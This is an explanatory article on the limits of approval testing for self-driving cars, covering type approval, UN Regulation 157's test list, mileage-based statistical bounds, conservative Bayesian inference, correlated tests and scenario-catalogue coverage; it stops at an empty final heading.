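# Why passing approval tests does not establish how a self-driving system behaves elsewhere

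## What is a driving system tested on before approval, and what is the result taken to show?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver. In a learned driving system, models trained on data handle perception, planning or both, whereas older designs relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand. In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell cars with such a system. An authority approves the whole design after examining documents and testing a sample vehicle. Every car built to that design may then go on the road, where it will meet situations that the tests did not cover. Regulators have long had to use test results to judge how brakes and other conventional parts will behave in untested conditions, and they have good reason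 to do so for those parts.

### Type approval and self-certification

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant requirements. The manufacturer applies and submits a description of the design and a vehicle that represents the type. A technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, then runs or witnesses the tests. If the documents and results meet the requirements, the authority issues a type-approval certificate. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved type. The authority must ensure that the manufacturer keeps production in line with that type, which is called conformity of production.

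The United States has no approval step before sale. The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. NHTSA (2020) explained in a notice on its test procedures that the manufacturer must exercise reasonable care but need not run the agency's tests. It may rely on simulation or engineering analysis, provided the vehicle would pass if the agency did test it. NHTSA issued the notice in response to driverless designs. The test for one standard uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, so it cannot be run on a vehicle that has no steering wheel. NHTSA decided that a manufacturer acting in good faith may still certify such a vehicle.

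Since 1968, NHTSA has bought new cars from dealers and sent them to contract laboratories for testing. A failed test can lead to an investigation and a recall. *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of the agency's compliance office, warns that a manufacturer who limits its own testing to the published procedures has no guarantee that its vehicle complies. The standards on the office's list at that time covered brakes, tyres, lamps, door locks, seat belts and similar equipment, and none set requirements for driving.

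Conformity-of-production checks, or in America the purchase of test cars from dealers, help show whether other cars match the tested sample. With software there is little doubt about this, since every car can carry an exact copy. These checks don't show whether a car that did well in the tested situations will do well in untested ones, and brakes and learned driving systems differ greatly in this respect.

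### Why a brake test can be short

In UN Regulation No 13-H, the braking rules for passenger cars, the United Nations prescribe a basic test that takes at most six stops. The driver brings the car to 100 km/h with cold brakes and stops it. The technical service does this with the car fully loaded and again with it nearly empty. The stopping distance s, in metres, must satisfy

s ≤ 0.1v + 0.0060v²

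where v is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the limit is 70 metres. The average deceleration must also reach 6.43 m/s².

The formula's 0.0060v² term is the distance a car covers while slowing to a stop at a constant 6.43 m/s². It comes from v²/2d, where d is the deceleration, with the speed converted from km/h. The 0.1v term is the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds, an allowance for the time before the brakes take full hold. An engineer who has measured the deceleration at 100 km/h can therefore estimate the stopping distance from 50 km/h without another run. The same formula would give a limit of 20 metres at that speed.

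The rules for trailers explicitly rely on this kind of calculation. A car that is allowed to tow a trailer without brakes does not have to be tested with one. The braking force equals the car's mass times its measured deceleration, and with a trailer the same force must slow a larger mass. A 1,500 kg car that decelerates at 9 m/s² alone would decelerate at 9 × 1,500 / 2,000 = 6.75 m/s² with a 500 kg trailer, which is above the required 5.4 m/s².

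The regulation adds tests for conditions where engineers know that simple extrapolation fails. Hot brakes grip less well, so the technical service heats them with 15 successive applications and measures again. The hot brakes must still achieve at least 75% of the prescribed performance and 60% of their own cold performance. Engineers know which conditions matter (speed, load, temperature, grip) and in which direction each one changes the result, so a few measurements near the unfavourable end can represent many others.

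There is no such equation for a learned driving system. Training sets the values of a very large number of internal parameters, and nobody can calculate from a few observed responses what the system will do in a new situation, or even list all the features its response depends on. The distance at which another car pulls in surely matters, but a low sun or an odd load on that car's roof might matter too. Engineers can use mechanics to calculate where the car will stop once the system applies the brakes, but not to predict whether it will apply them in time.

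A short driving test is better evidence about a human driver than about software. Examiners have no equation for the human brain, but they can assume that a candidate sees and understands a street much as other people do, and they use the test to check training and rule-following. Someone testing software has to establish ordinary sight and understanding as well. This difference weakens the analogy between licensing a person and approving a driving system. *New approaches for automated vehicles certification* (Galassi and Lagrange, 2020) described work based on that analogy, in which the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had commissioned a driving licence for software.

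### What the vehicle may meet, and how often

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day, in which an automated driving system (ADS) is designed to work. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of an ODD limited to motorways, with no pedestrians and speeds up to 60 km/h. This specification has only three short statements, but Shakeri notes that the domain itself can be infinite.

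For example, an automated car inside that domain is travelling at 60 km/h beside a slow queue when a car from the queue pulls in front of it at 20 km/h. If the gap between them can be anything from 10 to 40 metres, this is a *logical scenario*, a kind of situation whose parameters have ranges. Fixing the gap at 25 metres, along with the other car's sideways speed and type, the light and the road surface, gives a *concrete scenario* or *test case*, which a laboratory can run and score. Galassi and Lagrange describe how PEGASUS, a German research project launched in 2016, kept logical scenarios in a database and generated concrete test cases from them to run in simulation, on a proving ground or in traffic.

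The ODD settles only that such a cut-in is among the things the system must handle. It contains no frequencies. Those belong to the *operational distribution*, meaning how often each situation occurs in actual use. On a quiet motorway most drivers may leave 30 metres or more when they pull in; on a crowded one, gaps of 12 metres may be common. The *failure probability per scenario* is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution:

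p = Σ π(x) f(x)

Here each x is a concrete scenario, π(x) is the share of use it makes up, and f(x) is the chance that the system fails in it.

Suppose the system fails whenever a car cuts in less than 16 metres away with a low sun ahead, and never in any other cut-in. If 1 in 10,000 cut-ins meets both conditions, the system's probability of failure per cut-in is 1 in 10,000. On a road where commuters drive west every evening and leave smaller gaps, the share might be 1 in 1,000, which would make failure per cut-in ten times as likely even though the software and the ODD are the same.

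### The test list of UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within one lane for long periods. The driver must stay available, and if the driver does not respond to a request to take over within 10 seconds, the system may begin to stop the car. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It was the first UN regulation for an automated driving system, and general rules did not follow until 2026. The original version covers passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted an amendment in June 2022 that raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added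 lane changes.

The original text places a very broad duty on the system. It must "manage all situations including failures" and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must also be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk may not exceed that of a car driven manually by a competent and careful driver. The technical service must run or witness at least six kinds of test to check the driving itself.

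| Test situation | What the technical service must include at least |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | Five minutes of driving, with a lead vehicle that swerves and another vehicle close alongside |
| An obstacle in the lane | A stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian; a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h; an obstacle partly in the lane; several in a row; a curve |
| Following another vehicle | The whole speed range, straight and curved road, and a lead vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more |
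| Another vehicle cuts in | Different gaps, closing speeds and sideways speeds, including cases where a collision is unavoidable |
| The vehicle ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle | A stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian, a blocked lane, and several obstacles in a row |
| Field of view | Motorcycles and pedestrians at the far edge of the neighbouring lanes, up to the declared range of at least 46 metres ahead |

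The technical service also checks the handover to the driver and observes a drive in real traffic. It assesses further scenarios, by testing or on paper, if it sees a reason to. The text's examples include construction zones, emergency vehicles, faded lane markings and service personnel directing traffic.

For the cut-in, the regulation fixes a threshold in terms of time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The clock reading counts at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is then greater than

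v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. This holds if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example above the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, so the threshold is 1.28 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 14 metres. At 15 metres the system has to avoid the collision. At 10 metres a collision would not by itself count as a failure, though the system may not switch off or unreasonably change its strategy.

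This formula also comes from brake physics. It describes a car that slows at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds, and so gives the gaps at which a system that reacts that quickly could stop in time. Only observation can show whether a particular system promptly recognises the intruding car at 15, 18 and 31 metres, by day and in drizzle, and the tests cover only some of these cases.

For conditions without a fixed threshold, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. An annex offers, as guidance, a model of such a driver based largely on Japanese data. Once the other car has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, comes 0.6 seconds later. In the example, the gap shrinks by almost 13 metres before this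 driver's car begins to slow. Simulations with the model separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. The benchmark sets the standard for each case but not the number of cases to be tested.

The technical service mainly decides that number and the choice of cases, because the regulation gives few exact values for the tests. The service picks the speed, the type of target and its sideways offset, and the curvature of the lane, and records them so that others can repeat the test. It may also try any other combination within the system's declared boundaries, and it selects the route and time of day for the drive in traffic. This freedom makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a system to a few known cases. The United Nations calls the list "a minimum set of tests" and words the pass criteria to cover every combination of parameters in which the system is designed to work. A later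 United Nations version adds guidance on judging how difficult a test is.

The list of tests is the same whether engineers wrote the driving rules or a model learned them. If a system continues to learn, the manufacturer must document how it processes the data. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. The approval form includes a table of countries where the manufacturer declares that the system has been assessed against local traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two industry associations proposed that manufacturers also supply information on testing in each territory, and that the approving authority consult the receiving authorities at least 30 days beforehand.

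### From passed cases to the whole domain

Tests are only part of the evidence under Regulation 157. The authority also examines the manufacturer's analysis of hazards, audits its safety management and makes spot checks. Based on all this evidence, the residual risk, the risk of harm that remains after testing and repair, "is deemed to be acceptable" for the type to enter service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

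In 2016, before the regulation existed, the European Commission's *Background paper on the vehicle assessment and certification needs*, written for a working group on automated vehicles, noted that type-approval tests can assess only a limited number of situations and that passing them may not be enough to demonstrate safety in all driving conditions. It also pointed out that manufacturers can alter a car by download after approval, whereas the procedure assumes that the car's characteristics are fixed. Galassi and Lagrange took a similar view in 2020, writing that a few simple physical tests of the traditional kind are not enough for automated vehicles.

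When a system passes the cases a technical service chose, the result is taken to show that it will behave safely across its ODD, in whatever mix of situations its users meet, so that p is acceptably small. Mechanics justifies this inference for a brake, but not for a learned driver. Statistics could justify it if there were enough test cases and they were drawn at random from the operational distribution, but a technical service picks only a few cut-ins and chooses them by judgement.

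## How much does a clean record prove if the tests are a fair sample of real driving?

Suppose a technical service drew its cut-ins at random from those the system would meet in real driving, instead of choosing them by judgement. Suppose also that the software stays the same throughout the tests, that each result is independent of the others, and that the examiners notice every failure. No approval test comes close to meeting these conditions, but they are the most favourable ones for learning from a clean record, and a short calculation shows how much one could learn under them.

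### The 3/n bound

A system with failure probability p per scenario passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

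p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A system that failed in more than 1% of scenarios would have less than a 5% chance of producing that record. In this sense, the examiners can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A failure probability of 1% would be intolerable on the road. A commuter who meets two cut-ins a day would see a failure about every seven weeks. The 300 tests don't suggest that the system is this bad, but they can't rule out failure rates far below 1% either. The system that fails in close cut-ins under a low sun, or 1 in 10,000 of all cut-ins, would have a 97% chance of passing 300 randomly drawn cut-ins. The examiners would need to test about 30,000 cut-ins to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

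### From cut-ins to deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths. They treated each mile as an independent test with the same chance of a death. Their benchmark was the death rate for American drivers in 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive this far without a death before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

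The required distance depends on the benchmark. *Driving to Safety* used the average death rate for all roads and all drivers. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and it was 1.34 in 2022. At that rate, 224 million miles would be enough. A stricter benchmark, such as the careful driver of UN Regulation 157, increases the distance, since the national average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If careful drivers had half the death rate used in *Driving to Safety*, the required distance would double to 550 million miles. The distance also grows for a system that works only on motorways, because motorways have fewer deaths per mile, so the system has a lower rate to match.

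A clean record of 275 million miles would still not show that the system is safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference statistically, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The distances are this long because chance affects the number of deaths. Over 11.3 billion miles, one would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with the safer fleet. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by ten, so a gap of 25 would usually be detectable, but not always. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

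Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. The table shows the distances for three human benchmarks and, in brackets, how long the same hundred cars would take to drive them.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, from a clean record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
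| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate below the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A developer can drive 1.6 million miles before release, but is unlikely to do so without a crash. Google's fleet had 11 crashes in its 1.3 million miles, seven of them too minor to require a report to the state's vehicle authority. The human crash rate is also uncertain, because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would put the true rate at 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported one.

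A good crash record also does not establish a low death rate. Human drivers have roughly one death for every 174 reported crashes, but that ratio reflects the mistakes people make and need not hold for an ADS. A learned system might avoid nearly every minor bump and still, once in many millions of miles, fail to recognise a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

### The effect of one failure

If one of the tests fails, the examiners have to ask how likely a bad system was to produce at most one failure. The equation becomes

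(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

and its solution is p ≈ 4.74/n. The claim of 1% then takes about 474 tests, and the claim about deaths takes 435 million miles. With two deaths it takes 578 million.

These figures hold if the testers fixed the distance in advance. A manufacturer who plans for 275 million miles, has a death and then asks to continue to 435 million gives a bad system a second chance to pass. A fleet with exactly the human death rate would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%. If engineers repair the fault that caused the death, the earlier miles belong to a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

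### The miles come after release

No manufacturer will run a hundred cars for 12 years with frozen software before selling any, and one that did would probably still fail the test. The test is designed so that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. To have an even chance, a fleet would need a death rate about 4.3 times lower than that of human drivers.

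A test that allows some deaths is less likely to fail a good system, but it takes longer. The manufacturer could test for 960 million miles and accept up to five deaths. A system twice as safe as human drivers would then pass slightly more often than it failed. The test would take the hundred cars 44 years, and about five people would die during it.

After release, customers can cover the same distance quickly: 100,000 of them driving 10,000 miles a year each would cover a billion miles in the first year. So the evidence that would justify selling the cars only becomes available after they are in use, and until enough of it accumulates, the customers and everyone around them bear an unknown risk. An authority that demands statistical proof before release blocks every system, including any that would save lives, so to approve a system it has to rely on other grounds.

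Test miles are also hard to interpret because trained operators usually sit behind the wheel and take over when they see trouble coming. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers can analyse each incident afterwards to assess what the car would have done on its own. A death that an operator prevented therefore counts against the car only if this analysis is right.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They recommended other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests, but expected some uncertainty to remain, so they also proposed pilot projects with shared liability and regulation that authorities revise as evidence comes in.

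### Earlier results from aviation software

The arithmetic was familiar to reliability engineers long before anyone applied it to cars. Civil aviation asks for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from some critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what failure-free operation can contribute to such a claim. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

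t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a thousand more, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure must first watch for a billion hours. A shorter test adds little to what the observer already believed. Someone who concludes from a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

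Finding and repairing faults leaves rare ones behind, because testers meet the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini examined data from one command and control system in which each failure was followed by a repair. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Each further gain in reliability required more testing than the one before. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

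Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA calculated, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

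They also considered a common remedy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority decides. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers would have to establish that independence, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing by experiment that joint failures are as rare as required would take as much testing as the whole system would. The argument applies equally to a car in which a second, separate system checks the first.

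Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. At 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles corresponds to about 2.7 deaths in 10 million hours. A self-driving system that only matches human drivers therefore has a failure rate slightly too high to count as ultrareliable, while one that is ten times safer is well below the limit. Carmakers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can put far more copies of a system into use.

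Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier basic message still held. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt had moved to whether the simulated environment was accurate and whether testers recognised every failure. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

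### Conservative Bayesian inference

The developers of an ADS have also analysed hazards, run simulations and perhaps verified parts of the software, but the 3/n bound does not include this evidence. An assessor can include it by using Bayesian statistics. The assessor treats the failure rate as unknown, uses the evidence to set an initial degree of confidence about its value, and updates that confidence with the test results. This gives the probability that the system is good given its record, which is a more natural quantity to ask for than the RAND calculation's probability of a clean record if the system is bad.

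Bayesian inference usually requires the assessor to supply a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible range of the failure rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed. When failures are as rare as road deaths, the test results cannot correct a poorly chosen prior, so an arbitrary choice can determine the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution consistent with those statements, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

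Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars, using the RAND figures for comparison. The assessor makes two statements before road testing:

- With confidence θ, the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. In their example ε is a hundred times lower than the human rate, or about one death in 9 billion miles.
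- The rate is certainly not below some tiny value, for which they take 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting.

The claim to be tested is that the rate is no higher than p, the human rate. Among all the priors that fit the two statements, the least favourable one after a clean record puts its whole weight on two points. The weight θ sits exactly at the goal ε, the worst value that still meets it. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, where the car violates the claim but is as likely as possible to have produced a clean record anyway. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

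θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With θ = 0.9, the assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 0.1 the odds begin at 1 to 9 and must improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

Under the same formula, an assessor who initially gives the goal a 50% chance of being met needs 273 million miles, almost the same as in the RAND calculation, while one who starts at 95% needs none. The saving in miles comes entirely from the assessor's prior belief, so it is only as well justified as that belief.

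For a confidence of 90%, those grounds must be strong enough for the assessor to believe, before any road test, that the car is probably a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simulation and from verifying safety subsystems, such as a simple monitor without machine learning that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a monitor by established methods, which they can't do with a learned driving system. But the monitor can only stop the car for a danger it detects, and detecting danger in traffic is itself a large part of the problem.

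The remaining source of prior evidence is the history of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if n earlier products of the same kind all met their goal, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in a row. Counting just one product as a success at ε with 95% confidence would require a clean record of about 27.5 billion miles for that product. No family of driving systems has such a history. CBI can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if the assessor already has good prior evidence.

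A failure increases the required distance much more under CBI than in the classical calculation. One death changes the least favourable prior by moving the weight θ down to the smallest permitted rate, 10⁻¹⁵. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the car being good. Under the same assumptions as before, with θ = 0.9, the distance needed to claim the human rate rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation with one death. Zhao and colleagues defend this severity as serving public safety, since no hidden optimistic assumption remains in the prior. Their two statements also imply that no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than ε.

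The method gives a cautious answer only to the exact question the assessor uses it for. Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the prior least favourable for a bound on the failure rate differs from the one least favourable for the chance of operating without failure in future. An assessor who reuses the prior from one question for the other may get an answer that is too optimistic.

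Poor records can also make a system look safer than it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. It finds that logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if they record only that the monitor was wrong, not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. This can happen even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously.

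CBI is perhaps more useful for deciding how fast to expand a fleet than for proving safety in advance. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer releases vehicles in stages, and safe operation in one stage supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. The 1993 formula gives a rough idea of how large each stage could be. With no prior opinion, 10 million miles without a death gives a 91% chance of another million without one, but only a 50% chance of another 10 million. Zhao and colleagues, and later *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), extend CBI to cars whose software or surroundings change, which raises further problems.

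### When the tests are not independent

All of these calculations except the analysis of three-version software assume that the result of each test or mile is independent of the others. A fair sample can violate this assumption. Suppose a technical service picks one day of the year at random and records 300 cut-ins on it. Each cut-in, taken singly, is a fair draw from the operational distribution, but all 300 share that day's weather, so where the weather decides the outcome they are in effect one test. If the day is overcast, none of them involves a low sun, and the system with the low-sun fault passes them all.

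*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to include doubt about whether tests are independent. Its model has two unknowns, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed directly by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes both tend to cluster. If λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test. With x = 1 in 10,000, it then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record whether there are ten tests or ten million, so tests after the first add no information.

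The assessors were fairly confident that the tests were independent, but allowed a 5% chance that the results cluster and another 5% that failures and successes tend to alternate. They wanted to show that the probability of failure was below 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulated, their guaranteed confidence in this first rose much as it does for independent tests, then peaked and fell towards zero.

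This follows from comparing explanations for the clean record. If the tests are independent, a system with a small failure probability should eventually fail, so this explanation fits less well the longer the record stays clean. Strong clustering, a set of tests that happened to be easy, or an examiner's procedure that overlooks failures would each explain a long clean record as well as a short one. After enough clean tests, these possibilities, however unlikely at first, outweigh the others unless the assessor has separate evidence against them. Allowing for the possibility that results alternate made no visible difference, because a long clean record is already evidence against alternation.

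A companion study, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the failure probability that an assessor must allow for. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the results are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the system's failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the results cluster, the guaranteed bound rises to 1 in 10.

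The study also considers road deaths, where the goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers and successive miles may not be independent. In this case, a few failures can, surprisingly, help build confidence. If a car has one fatal failure and then drives a very long way without another, it cannot be a system that always fails or always succeeds, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, but this takes far more driving than a clean record would require if miles were independent, and even more if the failures came in succession.

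If the few failures are isolated, and the assessor thought before testing that clustered failures were at least as likely as the car meeting its goal, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero no matter how many clean miles the car drives.

These results rest on an unrealistic extreme, a car that either drives perfectly for ever or fails on every mile. Milder clustering would matter less, and Salako and Zhao find situations in which assuming independence does little harm. But CBI gives the worst case that the assessor's evidence leaves open, so the remedy is to gather evidence that excludes it. Examiners can spread the tests over many days, places and traffic conditions, and check separately that they would notice a failure. In the example of the low sun, 300 cut-ins from 300 randomly chosen days come close to supporting the 1% bound, while 300 from a single day mostly show how the system copes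 with that day's weather.

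## Can a catalogue of scenarios cover everything the vehicle will meet?

Most cut-ins in a random sample would be easy ones, with a wide gap and good light, and nearly any system would pass them. Engineers prefer to test the difficult ones, so they keep a catalogue of logical scenarios, as the PEGASUS project did, and pick concrete test cases from each. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the industry largely resists proving safety by mileage, because of the cost and the risk, and favours such scenario-based testing. A new software version would also reset the mileage count to zero, but a developer can test it against the catalogue within weeks.

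### How engineers build a catalogue

Some scenarios come from experts who analyse the driving task, the traffic rules and the system's likely weaknesses. Others come from data, either crash records or recordings of everyday driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) names four existing databases: Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. Organisations usually collect scenarios from a single region or country and store them in their own format. Two European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, are therefore linking the databases so that users can search them all at once.

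Each source of scenarios leaves something out. Crash records contain situations that people handled badly, but a learned system may have trouble with different ones. Recordings of everyday driving show how often each situation occurs but include few dangerous ones. Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded, but they may not think of all of them.

To turn recordings into a catalogue, engineers or a clustering program assign each stretch of driving to a type, such as free driving, lane change or cut-in, and measure the range of gaps and speeds within each type. The recordings themselves often make poor test cases. In an example from *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), one version of a system moves into a gap between two cars without keeping a safe distance. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the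 same recording no longer tests a lane change. Engineers therefore have to generate new concrete cases for each version.

Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, used a catalogue of this kind before it took the human driver out of its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. The scenarios came from human crashes and near-crashes, the company's test drives and expert knowledge, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). In each one, another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve. Waymo compares the result with that of a modelled driver who is sober and never looks away from the conflict. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, this modelled driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. The car has to do at least as well as the modelled driver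 in each group of related scenarios, though not in every scenario. Kusano and colleagues argue that, after ten years of road testing, the catalogue is converging on a representative set for the areas where the cars drive.

### Eight parameters and 100 million cases

A cut-in has at least eight parameters that could matter: the gap, the closing speed, the other car's sideways speed and type, the height and direction of the sun, the rain, and the road's grip. With ten values for each, there are 100 million test cases. Running them one after another, at one minute each, would take about 190 years. A thousand computers could simulate them in ten weeks, but a ninth parameter would increase that to nearly two years, and the cut-in is only one logical scenario.

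In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the mileage that a statistical proof would require into a number of scenarios and compared it with the number a developer could feasibly simulate. The feasible number was about a tenth of the required number.

In related calculations, Amersbach and Winner looked for ways to test fewer cases. They took nine motorway scenarios, eight from the PEGASUS project and one modelled on a Tesla crash in Switzerland, and chose plausible parameters and step sizes, which gave about 10³¹ combinations. Testers can avoid running them all if a failure depends on only a few conditions at once. Under *t-wise coverage*, every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. In the example with eight parameters, covering every pair of values takes at least 100 cases, and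 one of them will combine the shortest gap with the lowest sun. That is enough to expose a fault that occurs whenever the gap is short and the sun is low. If the fault also requires a wet road, the testers must cover every triple of values, which takes at least 1,000 cases.

No reported failure in other kinds of software had involved a combination of more than six conditions. No such data existed for automated driving, so Amersbach and Winner assumed three in the best case and ten in the worst. They also proposed testing the system's functions separately: detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their movement, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. The position of the sun affects only detection and classification, so testers can ignore it when testing planning. A single function is simpler than the whole system, so fewer conditions should be needed to make it fail. Testers can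 also use one set of perception tests for several similar scenarios.

Together these measures reduced the number of tests from 6.8 million to 50,000 in the best case, and from 670 trillion to 31 trillion in the worst. At a minute each, 50,000 tests take five weeks and 31 trillion take 59 million years. The number of tests needed depends almost entirely on how many conditions it takes to make the system fail, which nobody knew. Amersbach and Winner also left open whether separate tests can fully replace tests of the whole system. Separate tests are hard to apply to a learned driving system in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no separate classification or prediction to check.

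*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers and lists coverage and the explosion in the number of scenarios among the open problems. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) proposes a new catalogue that combines 21 driving behaviours with a range of operating conditions. It still describes adequate coverage as an active research question and cites the gap that Amersbach and Winner found.

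### What the coverage measures count

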